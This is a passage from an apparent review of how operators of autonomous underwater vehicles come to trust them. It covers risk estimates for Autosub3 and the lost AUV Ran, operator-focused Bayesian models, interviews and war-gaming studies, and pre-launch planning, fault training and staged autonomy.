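The experts thought a typical fault was about 12 times as likely to cause the loss of the vehicle under an ice shelf as in open water, but their estimates of the probabilities differed widely. Brito and Griffiths sorted the experts into optimists and pessimists and built a separate risk model for each group, which seems wiser than averaging their estimates. Both groups were alarmed by an incident in which a line came loose and jammed the propulsion motor. The optimists gave it a 98 per cent chance of causing a loss under an ice shelf, and the pessimists gave it 83 per cent.

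Griffiths and Trembanis cite evidence that experts' ability to give unbiased probability estimates is unrelated to their technical expertise. They urge teams to publish their failures, because experts' judgements may improve when they know which faults have led to losses before. Comparison with other vehicles helps only a little. The manufacturer Hydroid had built about 150 AUVs and knew of none lost, whereas eight of the first ten Seagliders (an early underwater glider) were lost.

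To turn the judgements into a survival curve, Brito and Griffiths adapted the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which assumes no particular shape for the curve. In its usual form, each loss lowers the estimated chance of survival by a step, and the size of the step depends on how many missions had got that far. In the adapted form, each fault counts as a fraction of a loss:

S(r) = ∏ (1 − Pᵢ/nᵢ), over all faults before distance r

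Pᵢ is the judged probability that fault *i* would cause the loss of the vehicle, and nᵢ is the number of missions still running at the distance where the fault occurred. If 20 missions had reached 30 kilometres and one then developed a fault with a 50 per cent chance of causing a loss, the curve would fall to 1 − 0.5/20, or 0.975, of its previous value.

### A decision under Pine Island Glacier

The Southampton team used this method to decide whether to send Autosub3 under Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica in 2009. The director of the National Oceanography Centre was willing to accept a 20 per cent chance of losing the vehicle on the scientists' preferred programme, assuming no sea ice. The optimists' model gave a 53 per cent chance of loss, and the pessimists' model gave 86 per cent.

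The engineers redesigned a faulty fin actuator and removed that mission's faults from the record. They also planned to track the vehicle for 43 kilometres before it went under the ice. These steps brought the estimate within the director's limit, though the calculation also assumed that Autosub3 would complete ten 5-kilometre missions without a fault.

Deleting a fault from the record is reasonable if the repair has cured it. Experts also have to judge whether it has, and Brito and Dawson (2020) point out that earlier research had not examined how reliable such judgements are.

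Three missions under the glacier went well. On the fourth, Autosub3 hit the ice 55 kilometres in and damaged its nose, but got out without help. In-house experts estimated a 58 per cent chance that such an incident would lead to the loss of the vehicle. The scientists wanted two more missions because Autosub3 had just discovered a ridge some 300 metres high on the seabed. With the collision added to the record, Brito and Griffiths estimated the risk of loss at about 5 per cent per mission and 9 per cent for both, assuming 100 kilometres under the ice and 48 kilometres of tracking. The director approved the missions, and Autosub3 returned from both.

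The fitted curve gives those figures if the 48 tracked kilometres count as part of the 100. If the vehicle first covers 48 kilometres in open water and then 100 under the ice, the curve gives a risk of about 8 per cent per mission and 15 per cent for the pair. The director might well have approved that too, but the difference shows how much a risk estimate can depend on a detail that few operators would think to check.

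### The loss of Ran

Ran, a seven-metre AUV belonging to the University of Gothenburg, had completed about ten expeditions by January 2024, according to *Underwater unmanned vehicle missing under Doomsday Glacier* (2024). The University of Gothenburg's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica* reports that in 2022 Ran travelled more than 1,000 kilometres in 27 days beneath Antarctica's Dotson Ice Shelf. It went back under the same shelf on the last planned dive of the 2024 expedition and never reached the meeting point. The crew searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones but found nothing.

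The earlier success was limited evidence of reliability. If the risk per kilometre was constant, then after 1,000 kilometres without a loss the rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent per kilometre at 95 per cent confidence, which would mean a 26 per cent chance of loss on a 100-kilometre dive. The University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* quotes the expedition's leader, Anna Wåhlin, as saying afterwards that the team had known something like the loss could happen.

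Investigators had even less evidence than in 2005, when they knew where the vehicle was. The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration, the research programme that Ran served, says that the ship had no continuous contact with the vehicle under the ice. A collision, a navigation error and a dead battery would all have looked the same from the ship, because in each case the vehicle would not have appeared when expected. Ran's replacement, due this winter, will have better navigation and more robust decision support for emergencies. Nobody can say whether either would have saved Ran, but both are sensible improvements for any vehicle that works under ice.

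If nobody can explain a loss, the next team also cannot remove it from the record as a fault that someone has fixed, and cannot tell whether its own vehicle has the same weakness.

### When the record stops applying

Ice changes the consequences of a fault, and a new coast can too. An AUV that surfaces early in the open ocean can wait for its ship, but near land it may drift onto rocks or into a shipping lane. The experts' average estimates for open and coastal water are close, but the coast where the vehicle will operate may be very different from the average.

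*A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* describes how to adjust the experts' judgements to new conditions without consulting them all again. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked factors with a table of probabilities for each link. The experts had based their judgements on first-year ice covering half the sea and a ship able to break ice two metres thick. Changing the network's inputs to complete ice cover, mostly about two metres thick, raised the upper end of a fault's estimated risk from the 3–10 per cent band to 20–30 per cent. The method still needs a starting case reasonably like the new one, so judgements made for open water could not be adjusted to a rocky coast.

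Changes to the vehicle also make its record a weaker guide to its reliability. Between 1996 and 2000 the Autosub team gradually changed 30 to 40 per cent of the vehicle's onboard software, mainly to add functions. Griffiths and colleagues found that changes and new systems temporarily made the vehicle less reliable. Removing equipment can also cause faults. When engineers removed an upward-looking sonar from Autosub3, a side effect sent the vehicle off in an uncontrolled direction. The optimists put the chance of that fault leading to a loss under an ice shelf at 65 per cent, and the pessimists put it at 78 per cent.

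After a software update, earlier missions remain good evidence about parts the update did not affect, such as the pressure hull, but they are weaker evidence about navigation if the update changed the navigation code. A team can record the software version and conditions of every mission. After a change, it can make short, closely tracked dives before relying on the older record again.

### Models that include the operator

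The Autosub estimates account for people mainly as a source of faults and leave out whether an operator will notice trouble and respond well. *Risk modeling of autonomous underwater vehicle operation focusing on the human operator* (2015) addresses this by using a Bayesian network to estimate the chance that operators monitor a mission successfully. Trust in the system is one of its inputs, along with time delay and lost status messages.

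Thieme and Utne developed a larger network in *A risk model for autonomous marine systems and operation*. Its final output, which they call human–autonomy collaboration, is the chance that operators and vehicle together perform adequately. Trust has three possible states in the network: distrust, adequate trust and overreliance. It depends on the vehicle's reliability, the feedback operators receive, and their workload, training and experience. Trust also affects the operators' situation awareness and performance.

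Thieme and Utne applied the network to a REMUS 100, a small AUV at their university in Trondheim, and obtained a 28.5 per cent chance of inadequate collaboration. This differs from the chance of losing the vehicle, since a team can work badly together and still recover it. The vehicle's reliability and its awareness of its own situation had the largest effects. Setting either to its worst state cut the chance of adequate collaboration by more than 25 percentage points. Setting operator training to its best level raised that chance by 5.8 points, and setting operator experience to its best level raised it by 5.3. False alarms and communication between operators had little effect.

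Those results depend heavily on the weights that Thieme and Utne chose. For a vehicle as autonomous as the REMUS, they gave the operators 35 per cent of the influence on the outcome and the vehicle 65 per cent, so any factor that acts through the operators was bound to look less important. Several inputs came from two operators' ratings after 12 missions, and others were assumptions. Thieme and Utne had no data to check the network's predictions against.

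The network's treatment of trust is its weakest part for anyone interested in calibration. Low reliability makes distrust more likely, middling reliability makes adequate trust more likely, and high reliability makes overreliance more likely. Complacency about a very reliable machine is a danger, but an operator who places great trust in a vehicle that deserves it is well calibrated, and the network has no state for that. It also doesn't represent reliance, such as a decision to abort a dive, separately from trust. Thieme and Utne left out the option of not using automation because they say AUV operators don't have it, but a supervisor who recalls a healthy vehicle comes close to exercising that option. They say that trust needs a better method of estimation, and they propose simulator studies to test and improve the network's numbers.

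## Finding out what operators expect and which decisions they want to keep

A reliability estimate shows how much trust a vehicle deserves, but not what operators will base their trust on or which decisions they will refuse to hand over. To find out, researchers have interviewed likely operators and had naval planners play through a fictional crisis. Both methods can be used before the vehicle is built, when designers can still change it cheaply. Their weakness is that people only describe or imagine what they would do, with no vehicle at risk.

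### Interviews about an unfinished vehicle

The fullest study concerns the Large Modifiable Underwater Mothership (MUM), a German AUV with interchangeable modules and a fuel cell for long journeys. The demonstrator is 25 metres long and 7 metres wide (Ocean News, *TKMS Receives AiP from DNV for an Autonomous Unmanned Watercraft*). *Trust your MUM* (Schmitz and Braun, 2025) reports on 21 interviews with potential operators, held between November 2022 and March 2023. The interviewees were judging a vehicle that nobody had seen in operation, since the first tests had still not taken place in May 2026 (Navy Leaders, *Regulator Green-Lights Design Of Uncrewed Underwater Drone Mothership*, 2026).

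The interviewees came from fields such as marine research, offshore energy, traffic safety and simulator training. The interviews were semi-structured, with a set list of topics but open questions. The interviewer asked people to name three things fundamental to their trust in a technology, first in general, then in their own field, then for MUM. Schmitz and Braun grouped the answers into themes, and the themes into broader dimensions. They warn that the sample is small and unrepresentative, so the results show what concerns exist but not how common they are.

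The interviewees wanted five things from the vehicle:

- *Explainability* meant being able to follow a particular decision. One interviewee argued that operators can't take responsibility for a decision unless they understand how the vehicle reached it.
- *Transparency* meant understanding the vehicle in general, including its limits and what it will do in an emergency. One person thought operators should know it "by heart". Another wanted it to present its plan for the day, with the weather and its reasons for expecting to cope.
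- *Redundancy* meant backups for parts such as propulsion, navigation and sensors, because nobody is on board to repair them. The vehicle should also be able to reach a safe state after a fault instead of aborting everything.
- *Reliability* meant few errors, a stable signal and obedience to traffic rules. For one interviewee, a mistake a week would be enough to shatter trust.
- *Competence* meant proof that the vehicle could do the job, such as live demonstrations, randomised tests, long-term studies or parts with a good record in other vehicles.

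These are reasonable demands, but a designer can't build directly from them. A "safe state", for example, is different in open water than under an ice shelf.

The interviewees called a vehicle "reliable" if it makes few errors, whereas Schmitz and Braun use the word for a vehicle that can be counted on to attempt the task at all. They use "competence" for doing the task well. By their definition, an AUV that always completes its route but brings back blurred photographs is reliable but incompetent. If a questionnaire only asks whether operators find a vehicle reliable, some might answer about how few errors it makes and others about whether it can be counted on to attempt the task.

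Several interviewees also wanted a manufacturer with a good reputation and a team they could call at any hour, and one recommended buying from "elephants in the business". A supplier's record is decent evidence about workmanship and support, but much weaker evidence about new decision-making software, which may have little in common with the company's earlier products. Some interviewees would also be reassured if competitors used the vehicle, but that helps only if the competitors checked it themselves.

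Schmitz and Braun add that the system should act in the operator's interest, a condition they take from the philosophical literature on trust. A vehicle that collected its users' data for its manufacturer would not meet this condition, however well it performed.

People in different lines of work also wanted different things. *From Emergence to Acceptance* (Schmitz, 2025) draws on the same interviews and reports that MUM appealed strongly for research under Arctic ice, where few alternatives exist. Interviewees were more sceptical about its use in offshore energy, because existing systems already do the job. Some interviewees thought they could operate MUM with little preparation, while others doubted they could do so even after special training.

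### Wanting both autonomy and a stop button

Many interviewees argued both for and against autonomy in the same conversation. They liked the idea of working ashore, sending machines to do dangerous jobs and reaching places that people and ROVs cannot. But they doubted that software could handle unforeseen situations or exercise the unwritten judgement that sailors call good seamanship. One pointed out that machines have never overruled people in seafaring, and that even an autopilot will hold its course when there is a rock ahead.

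One interviewee said that if people want to monitor and intervene all the time, they may as well keep using ROVs. Others wanted constant supervision even though they knew the acoustic link would not allow it. The table lists what the interviewees wanted on the left and, on the right, what each wish would require under water given the limits of acoustic communication.

| What an interviewee wanted | What it would require |
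|---|---|
| Let the vehicle act freely in open areas where it endangers nobody | No contact during the mission |
| Do a lot of planning, then press a button to start | A plan that covers likely problems |
| Approve the next step at a work site with a short message | A few bytes each way, and a vehicle that can wait for the answer |
| Be able to order "stop now" at any time | A working link at every moment, and a safe way to stop |
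| Override any decision, even if this destroys the vehicle | A working link, and enough information to judge better than the vehicle |

Asking operators which decisions they want to make, at what stage and with what information, is more useful than asking whether they want control, because they will nearly always say yes to that. An operator who has no picture and only a two-minute-old position for the vehicle may do more harm by overriding it than by leaving it alone.

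Designers can't safely infer the answers from someone's job either. Schmitz and Braun found no clear sign that members of the same profession agreed on how to divide the work between people and machines.

### Whether a feeling of control would calibrate trust

According to the study, participants were more willing to delegate when they kept a sense of personal agency, even if they could no longer intervene. This would suit AUVs well, since their operators often can't intervene.

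The evidence for it is thin and rests mainly on one interviewee, Y3558, who described sailing to another research area and leaving a vehicle beyond communication range. He accepted that he could no longer intervene, and added, "But that's my decision." Yet he also wanted an emergency stop that would work at any time, and said that people should always have the last word. He spoke of "our vehicle", so he may have been describing one his team already used. Two other quotations in the same category are only about people programming the machine or standing behind it. Schmitz and Braun did not compare people with a stronger and a weaker sense of agency, or measure how much anyone delegated.

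The claim is still a plausible hypothesis. Sentry's expedition leader makes much the same choice when the ship leaves to do other work. But it isn't clear what produces the feeling. Schmitz and Braun attribute it to deciding to deploy the vehicle, whereas Schmitz attributes it to setting the initial parameters, such as the route. Setting a route changes what the vehicle does, but signing a launch form may change only how the operator feels.

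Experiments with other machines and tasks give the hypothesis little support. In *The influence of robot autonomy on sense of control and trust*, players in a game chose boxes for a robot to collect, and some robots disobeyed. Disobedience that helped the player generally increased trust, except when the robot was unreliable at avoiding losses. Trust was unrelated to how much control players felt they had. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they preferred. Giving operators a choice that has no effect may therefore reassure them less than a designer hopes. Neither set of experiments involved professionals responsible for an expensive vehicle, who might react differently.

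Even if a feeling of control does increase trust, it would not calibrate that trust. Suppose one AUV completes 95 per cent of its missions and another completes 60 per cent, but operators expect 80 per cent from the first and 75 per cent from the second. Their expectations are 15 points too low for the first and 15 points too high for the second. If a reassuring launch procedure then raises both expectations by 10 points, they become 5 points too low for the first and 25 points too high for the second. The average error is still 15 points, and operators still see a difference of 5 points between vehicles that are really 35 points apart.

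Schmitz and Braun distinguish well-founded trust, which is based on the properties that make a system trustworthy, from unfounded trust. They expect that increasing unfounded trust will lead to disappointment and eventually reduce acceptance.

Giving operators real choices before launch is more likely to calibrate their trust. They could set how far the vehicle may go, how much battery it must keep in reserve and what it should do if it loses contact. If they know its record, they can set tighter limits where it has performed badly. To test whether operators are responding to the record or just like being able to choose the settings, an experiment could give some of them a less reliable vehicle and measure whether they trust it less and restrict it more.

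*The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* (Albrecht, Braun and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, "meaningful human control", which requires a person to be involved closely enough in a machine's decisions to be responsible for the results. The person must take a significant part in the decisions and have the expertise to judge them. Choosing only when and how to use the machine is not enough, because the person does not control its later decisions. Nor is approving every decision, if the operator merely presses a button whenever a light comes on.

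By this standard, Y3558 controlled the launch but not what the vehicle did afterwards. The mission could still be acceptable, because Albrecht and colleagues accept other safeguards where the ethical stakes are lower and the system has proved safe enough. Mapping an empty stretch of seabed would probably meet those conditions, but choosing a target for a weapon would not.

### Who answers for the vehicle

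One of the MUM interviewees doubted that anyone would accept responsibility for a machine they did not completely control. Tärnholm and Liwång (2022) examine the problem in *Military autonomous underwater vehicles* through two invented missions. In both, a small AUV leaves the fictional Southland and spends three weeks near the enemy's harbour without human contact. It has to avoid fishing gear, a demilitarised zone and a neutral country's waters. The first vehicle is unarmed and brings back information about shipping, while the second carries a weapon and attacks designated ships.

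Tärnholm and Liwång see control of the unarmed vehicle mainly as a way to ensure that the mission succeeds, since a small AUV can do limited harm. The armed vehicle must distinguish legitimate targets from civilian ships and determine how much force is proportionate. It may also attack long after launch, when circumstances have changed and nobody can call it back. Tärnholm and Liwång conclude that accountability is vital for trust, and that an organisation should be able to trace each decision to someone who considered it morally and understood it technically.

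Accountability gives someone a reason to find out how well a vehicle works, as the director's limit on the risk to Autosub3 did for its engineers. An operator who knows that someone has set and enforced such a limit has better grounds for trust than one who knows only that the mission is going ahead.

Blame can also change reliance without changing trust. An operator who would be blamed for losing a vehicle, but not for wasting a day of ship time, has a reason to recall it early even if they believe it is working properly. Researchers who ask operators about trust should therefore also ask what happens to operators after each kind of mistake.

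Tärnholm and Liwång argue that people judge machines' mistakes more harshly than human ones and compare a new system's worst case with the normal risk of the human alternative. They recommend using unarmed vehicles in real operations first, to learn how reliable they are. They based these views on the two missions and existing literature, not on a study of operators. Giving weight to a rare disaster isn't undertrust if the loss would be severe enough, but it is a mistake to treat the disaster as likely because it is easy to imagine.

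### How rank and service culture affect the answers

On a naval vessel, an operator's willingness to rely on a machine may depend partly on command. For *Trust in Automation*, Field (2019) held interviews and focus groups with 7 civilians and 20 members of the British armed forces, including 9 submariners. They discussed automation in future control rooms, so the results apply to AUVs only by analogy. BAE Systems, a defence company that wanted to use such research in future submarines, helped fund the work.

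Some military participants said that their training prepared them to trust new technology because command responsibility determines how they give trust. Others thought bad experiences and the loss of personal autonomy made them less willing to trust it. A recurring fear was that automation would take over a teammate's tasks and reduce people's independence. Submariners expressed these attitudes more clearly and confidently than the other groups, but Field gives no counts and could not test for statistical differences.

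If the same attitudes exist among AUV crews, a more accurate vehicle will not remove them. A sonar operator may resist software that finds mines because it threatens a skilled job, and more evidence of accuracy could make the threat seem greater. An interviewer also needs to know whether a junior operator is giving a personal opinion or the commander's. Field grouped some participants with similar colleagues and others with different ones, and found a clear mismatch between what people said about trust and their underlying attitudes. That conclusion depends on interpreting transcripts, but it is a good reason to study operators' choices as well as their opinions.

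### A game about sending uncrewed vehicles

The Maritime Unmanned Systems Trust Game, from a NATO research centre in Italy, records both what operators expect and which decisions they want to keep. De Rosa and Strode's *Games to support disruptive technology adoption* describes a session of three to four hours. Players first fill in questionnaires about themselves and sort 21 cards by importance for trust in uncrewed systems. Each card names a factor, such as "reliability" or "user workload". Each player then plays a military decision-maker in the fictional Grey Land, whose rival is sending submarines into the ocean through gaps up to 410 nautical miles wide.

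The player receives nine more cards, one at a time and always in the same order. The cards contain news such as a detected threat, a weather forecast or an order to reduce tension. After each card, the player assesses the threat and decides whether to set up a surveillance barrier. The barrier can consist of crewed ships, uncrewed systems or both. The uncrewed systems include underwater gliders, robot boats and three sizes of UUV. The player records how many of each to send and which factors mattered most.

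Thirty people took part in three exercises, in groups of 7, 5 and 18. The group of five came from NATO's standing naval forces and insisted on playing as a team, so the researchers counted their answers as one participant's. All but one player showed a high affinity for technology, which makes them a poor guide to more reluctant colleagues.

De Rosa and Strode (2022), in *Exploring Trust in Unmanned Systems with the Maritime Unmanned System Trust Game*, report that reliability and failure rate came top in the combined rankings of both military and civilian players. Civilians put predictability third and transparency tenth, while military players put them thirteenth and fourteenth. Civilians also rated the operator's workload as important, but military players rated it very low. Most of the civilians in the largest exercise had a military background, so a simple contrast between sailors and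 scientists probably doesn't explain these differences.

The players' priorities changed once they had to choose forces. They most often cited endurance and the operator's situation awareness. Failure rate, which they had just ranked near the top, played only a small part, as did predictability and transparency. They tended to choose mixed forces, partly because uncrewed systems were too slow to deploy in a fast-changing situation. Players also saw uncrewed systems as less provocative because they are harder to detect.

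Failure rates may still matter to planners. The cards describing each vehicle covered features such as speed, endurance and detection range, and the published description mentions no failure rates, so players may have relied only on the information they had. The ranking was also about what matters for trust, while the game was about which vehicles to send, and a planner can trust a glider completely and still need something faster.

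The game also leaves out most of what makes trust difficult under water. Its information is always true, and none of the nine news cards is about a fault, a missing message or a lost vehicle. De Rosa and Strode say they did not design it to measure trust itself. It can show how planners weigh uncrewed systems against ships, but not whether a tired supervisor will recall a silent AUV at night when a storm is approaching.

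The MUM interviews can't answer that question either. The larger survey that Schmitz recommends would show how widespread the interviewees' views are, but it couldn't answer the question. A team that already runs AUVs could get closer to an answer by interviewing operators soon after a dive about the moments when they considered stepping in, then comparing their accounts with the commands in the mission log.

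## Preparing operators before launch

While an AUV is on deck, its operators can exchange files with it in seconds, but sending the same files through water would take hours. Before launch, they can also check the plan, agree on which parts of it the vehicle may change and practise handling problems. Engineers and navies have developed several ways of doing this, but hardly anyone has tested whether they make operators' trust better match the vehicle's performance.

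### Plans that operators can read

Johnson, Patrón and Lane (2007), in *The importance of trust between operator and AUV*, warned that operators may lack trust in an AUV that can modify its own plan, because its behaviour may look unpredictable. They proposed showing a mission's state and purpose in plain language, with graphics influenced by computer games so that they would feel familiar. Operators would use the same words and pictures to create and check a plan. They could then satisfy themselves that the plan was valid and the system competent before a real AUV ran it.

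AUV plans can be hard to read. *Mission Planning*, from the marine research centre MARUM in Bremen, describes a mission file as a list of waypoints, each with a position, depth, speed and time limit, written in a specific syntax. Suppose a planner wants a vehicle to stay 20 metres below the surface but types the 20 into the field for height above the seabed. The mistake is easy to miss in a column of numbers, but much easier to spot if the software displays "survey area A, 20 metres above the seabed".

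Johnson and colleagues' abstract presents a framework but reports no test with operators, so it is not evidence that the approach improves trust. A readable plan can show operators that the instructions are right, but not that the camera will work or that the software will make a sensible choice when the current changes. If familiar graphics also make operators more confident in the camera and software, they may trust the vehicle too much.

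### Setting goals in Neptune

SeeByte's Neptune, the replanning software described earlier, lets operators plan by goals instead of waypoints. They work in SeeTrack, a map and status display that can run with real vehicles or a simulator. SeeByte's *Neptune Technical Whitepaper* (2018) and Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018), in *Keep Me in the Loop*, describe the main steps:

1. The operator marks the areas to survey, any objects to revisit and the exclusion zones that vehicles must avoid.
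2. Neptune compares these goals with the sensors and software on each vehicle and tells the operator whether the mission is possible.
3. If a vehicle could do a task in several ways, such as inspecting an object in different patterns, the operator chooses one.
4. Neptune divides the tasks among the vehicles and draws a rehearsal track for each.
5. The operator accepts the division or reassigns tasks, then uploads the plan and releases the vehicles.

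This gives operators several choices before launch, and the second step can reveal that a planned mission cannot work. For example, a close inspection of suspected mines needs software that can detect and locate them, and that software needs sonar images and navigation data. Operators can also check and change the detailed settings, but SeeByte makes this step optional and intends it for experts.

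A Royal Navy UUV manager quoted in SeeByte's *Our Mission* said the team intended to use Neptune as the baseline planning tool for all its AUV missions. This testimonial on the company's website is decent evidence that people find the software useful, but it is no evidence of whether they trust it appropriately.

Neptune draws the rehearsal track before anyone knows what the vehicles will encounter, so the track is provisional. SeeByte's *Neptune* describes it as the path each vehicle "may take" and warns that the mission may diverge from it because of environmental conditions, faults or other unpredictable circumstances. A vehicle may turn its survey lines to suit the current. If its sonar software detects an object that looks like a mine, it can add an inspection to the plan for any suitable vehicle to carry out. A vehicle can also close an area to others while it works there. If one vehicle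 fails, the others can take over its tasks.

### Agreeing on deviations in advance

Operators can't know which of these changes will happen, but before launch the team can write down which ones each vehicle's software can make and how large they can be.

Suppose the rehearsal shows a vehicle finishing in 3 hours. The team agrees that it may turn its survey lines, surface once for a satellite fix, which takes 10 minutes, and inspect up to four objects at 10 minutes each. It must stay out of the exclusion zones and within 200 metres of the survey area. If turning the lines adds no time, the vehicle may take up to 3 hours 50 minutes. The operator therefore has no reason to recall a vehicle still working after 3 hours 20 minutes, but has reason to worry if it is still working after 4 hours, even if its reported position looks normal.

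SeeByte says that the Neptune software can be set to let one vehicle take over another's survey, and that this may lengthen the mission. If the team also allows this, the mission could last almost 7 hours, and a late return would be much weaker evidence of a fault. A team new to the software might leave this option off for its first few dives.

Wide limits prevent false alarms but hide faults, since a vehicle with a jammed fin may stay inside the permitted area for some time. No published trial seems to have measured either effect. SeeByte later won a contract to develop software that shows operators where a vehicle's actions differ from predictions, according to Ocean News & Technology's *SeeByte by DASA to Develop Future Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Concept*. Operators will still need to decide beforehand which differences matter.

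### Rules for aborting and for losing contact

A team also has to agree on when to end a mission, who may end it and what the vehicle will do if nobody can contact it. These rules have to suit the location. Autosub2's usual abort procedure would have trapped it under an ice shelf, so a vehicle there needs to try to return to open water before it floats up.

The rules also depend on equipment. SeeByte gives the example of a vehicle that should return to base when its health deteriorates. It cannot do this if no software is monitoring the battery, so Neptune requires each behaviour to declare what it needs. A crew that lacks such a check should test the abort procedure.

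The hardest rule to set is how long to wait before declaring an emergency when messages stop. Suppose a healthy vehicle sends a status message every 10 minutes during a 12-hour dive, 72 in all, and the acoustic link loses 30 per cent of them at random. On average, two or more messages in a row will go missing four or five times per dive, and each time will be a false alarm if the crew treats two missing messages as an emergency. Five in a row will go missing on only about one dive in nine, but waiting for the fifth takes 50 minutes. In practice losses often come in bursts, so the team should use records from similar water to choose the threshold.

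The crew and the vehicle must follow the same rule for lost contact. If the vehicle surfaces after an hour without contact but the crew expects it to continue its mission, the crew may search in the wrong place or leave it drifting near ships.

Agreed rules do not remove all anxiety. In *Trusting Autonomous Systems*, Greg Smith, a former commander of a US naval air squadron, describes how crews of ordinary aircraft react when a nearby drone loses its link. They know the drone will follow a programmed routine to regain contact, and being told helps, but they are still unnerved. They had some reason for caution, since several near-collisions in 2010 led one commander to ground his crewed aircraft at a remote base until he was assured that the control tower and the drone operators would follow procedures better. Operators need to know the rules and have evidence that people and machines follow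 them.

### Practising with faults

Serious faults are too rare and too expensive for operators to learn about them only at sea. Robb and colleagues describe a simulator box that runs Neptune on a simulated AUV. Trainers can use its configuration files to trigger faults or drain the battery faster, as bad conditions might. The operator sees the mission on the usual SeeTrack display.

Other developers have built similar tools. European Security & Defence's *Greensea IQ Launches Bayonet AUGV Operator Training Simulator* (2026) describes one for a robot that crawls along the seabed. The simulator replaces the live robot at the operator's own console, so trainees practise with the software they will use at sea. *LOTUSim* (2026) presents an open-source simulator for naval training and mission rehearsal, which can include aerial, surface and underwater vehicles. The paper argues that most marine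 simulators serve people who develop autonomy and sensors, with little thought for operators. It also argues that naval training needs realistic currents that change with depth and wind.

SeeByte says its simulator lets users practise missions "to build confidence in the system". Building confidence is a good aim only if the simulated vehicle is no better than the real one. A simulator that delivers every message on time, for instance, will leave operators unprepared for late or missing messages. Trainers should delay and drop messages about as often as the real link does.

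Injected faults can cause the opposite mistake if trainees come to expect them. Suppose an unexplained change of course happens in 90 per cent of faulty missions and 10 per cent of healthy ones. If trainers put a fault in half the practice missions, a change of course means a fault 90 per cent of the time. If only 5 per cent of real missions have a fault, the same change of course means a fault about 32 per cent of the time. Trainees who expect the practice rate at sea will end many healthy missions early.

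It is better to inject plenty of faults than to match the real rate, at which trainees would see one fault in 20 missions. It also helps to tell trainees how often faults really happen, and to include long missions in which the vehicle does odd but correct things and nothing goes wrong.

### Giving the vehicle more freedom in steps

Even after practising, operators don't have to hand over every decision at once. The Naval Research Advisory Committee's *How Autonomy Can Transform Naval Operations* (2012) suggested that new systems might need selectable modes, starting with complete human control and moving towards limited supervision as people's trust grows. The committee, which advised the US Navy, also expected experiments to reveal the software's limits, and said developers might then have to restrict its autonomy.

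The table below illustrates how a survey team could do this with one AUV. The steps and numbers are invented, and a team would have to adjust them according to how serious a mistake would be.

| What the vehicle may decide | Evidence needed before allowing more | Reason to allow less |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether to abort; it otherwise follows a fixed route | 10 dives in a row with no unexplained departure from the route | Repair the vehicle or stop diving if it leaves the route without explanation |
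| How to turn its survey lines and when to surface for a fix | 29 dives in a row with every change inside the agreed limits and explained by the logs | One change outside the limits, or a new navigation system |
| Which objects to inspect, within a set area and time | Another 29 such dives, and operators who correctly judge 18 of 20 simulated missions as healthy or faulty | One inspection outside the limits, or new sonar software |
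| How to reorder, add or drop tasks, within exclusion zones and a deadline | Not applicable | One unexplained change of plan, new planning software, or very different water |

After 10 dives without an unexplained departure, the true rate of such departures could still be as high as 26 per cent per dive, at 95 per cent confidence. After 29 such dives, it could still be as high as about 10 per cent. Those limits are acceptable if a bad decision would waste an hour, but far too loose if it could lead to the loss of the vehicle. Simulated missions also test the operators. If each mission is equally likely to be healthy or faulty, an operator who guesses will judge 18 or more out of 20 correctly only about once in 5,000 attempts.

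Before the first dive, the team should agree on what would justify giving the vehicle less autonomy. Otherwise, the team may withdraw all autonomy from a good vehicle after one frightening incident, or ignore a warning because a deadline is near.

Progress would be slow, because 29 long dives at 42 hours each, including turnaround, take about seven weeks of continuous work. A record of sensible turns on survey lines is also weak evidence that the vehicle will drop the right task when its battery runs low, because different software may make that decision.

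Satellite engineers face a similar problem, and *Toward Trusted Onboard AI* (2025) sets out a phased process for it. Engineers first train and test the software on a digital twin, a detailed computer model of the satellite. They then test it on recorded data from a comparable satellite. The software runs the satellite autonomously only in a later phase, and people still approve in advance the types of action it may take.

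An AUV team could run new planning software on the logs of old missions and ask experienced operators to judge its choices. This would be quick and put no vehicle at risk. But a log records only what happened on the route the vehicle took, so it can't show whether a different route would have worked.

### What the US Navy was told and what it does

The 2012 committee met more than 80 experts over about four months and decided that the navy had to build a community around autonomy and build trust among its users. It wanted the navy to involve fleet operators from the design stage, not just in the final experiments, and to plan crews, training and maintenance during design. It cited the US Air Force, which had been unprepared for how many people its Predator drones would need. The committee also wanted tests to combine simulation with fieldwork and to check whether a vehicle can complete a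 task in varying conditions, much as the navy tests people.

Much of this advice was about getting operators to accept the vehicles rather than calibrating their trust. Realistic tests would help with both, provided that sailors also learn about the failures.

By 2020 the navy's first UUV squadron was following some of the advice. USNI News reported that the squadron's sailors were training on two test vehicles in place of a larger model still to come. They found that anchoring one of the test vehicles caused navigation errors, because its builders had not designed it for that. The sailors reported the problem so that engineers could address it in the production vehicles.

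Most of the squadron's sailors came from submarines. Their commander, Rob Patchin, thought this might make UUVs harder for them to accept, because submariners are used to extremely reliable nuclear vessels and no affordable UUV can match that reliability. A submariner who expects near-perfection may treat an ordinary fault as proof that the whole vehicle is useless, so training has to change what submariners regard as normal.

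The US Navy has since created a separate job, robotics warfare specialist, for people who operate and maintain robots. *Where Robots Dare* (2025), from the US military's media service, DVIDS, described the new community as still developing its training. Under the job standard, *Robotics Warfare Specialist (RW)* (2026), specialists must now brief mission plans, run pre-mission checks, calculate energy use, mark exclusion zones, operate simulators and analyse logs afterwards. Their managers write emergency action plans and operating procedures. Specialists must also assess how well sensors are likely to work, which is a useful part of calibration, but their listed tasks do not include estimating how likely a vehicle is to complete its mission.

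In September 2026 the US Navy opened a centre in Virginia to train sailors and develop robotic systems for the fleet. *US Navy stands up hub to prepare unmanned systems for combat* (Ceder, 2026) quotes the navy's chief, Admiral Daryl Caudle: "A prototype is not combat power." Caudle said that combat power takes a trained sailor, a reliable system, and suitable tactics, maintenance and command. The navy also tests equipment with allies and companies. *From CONOPS to Kill Chains* (Strachan, 2026) describes one test in the Lanternfish exercise, in which companies' sonars detected and located AUVs. The exercise was meant to develop and demonstrate equipment and help the participants work together, so it is not evidence about operators' trust.

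The navy has therefore acted on much of the advice about people, though it took more than ten years. Public criteria for giving a vehicle more autonomy as it proves reliable are harder to find, and this part of the advice is the most relevant to calibrating operators' trust.

### Whether experience matters more than design

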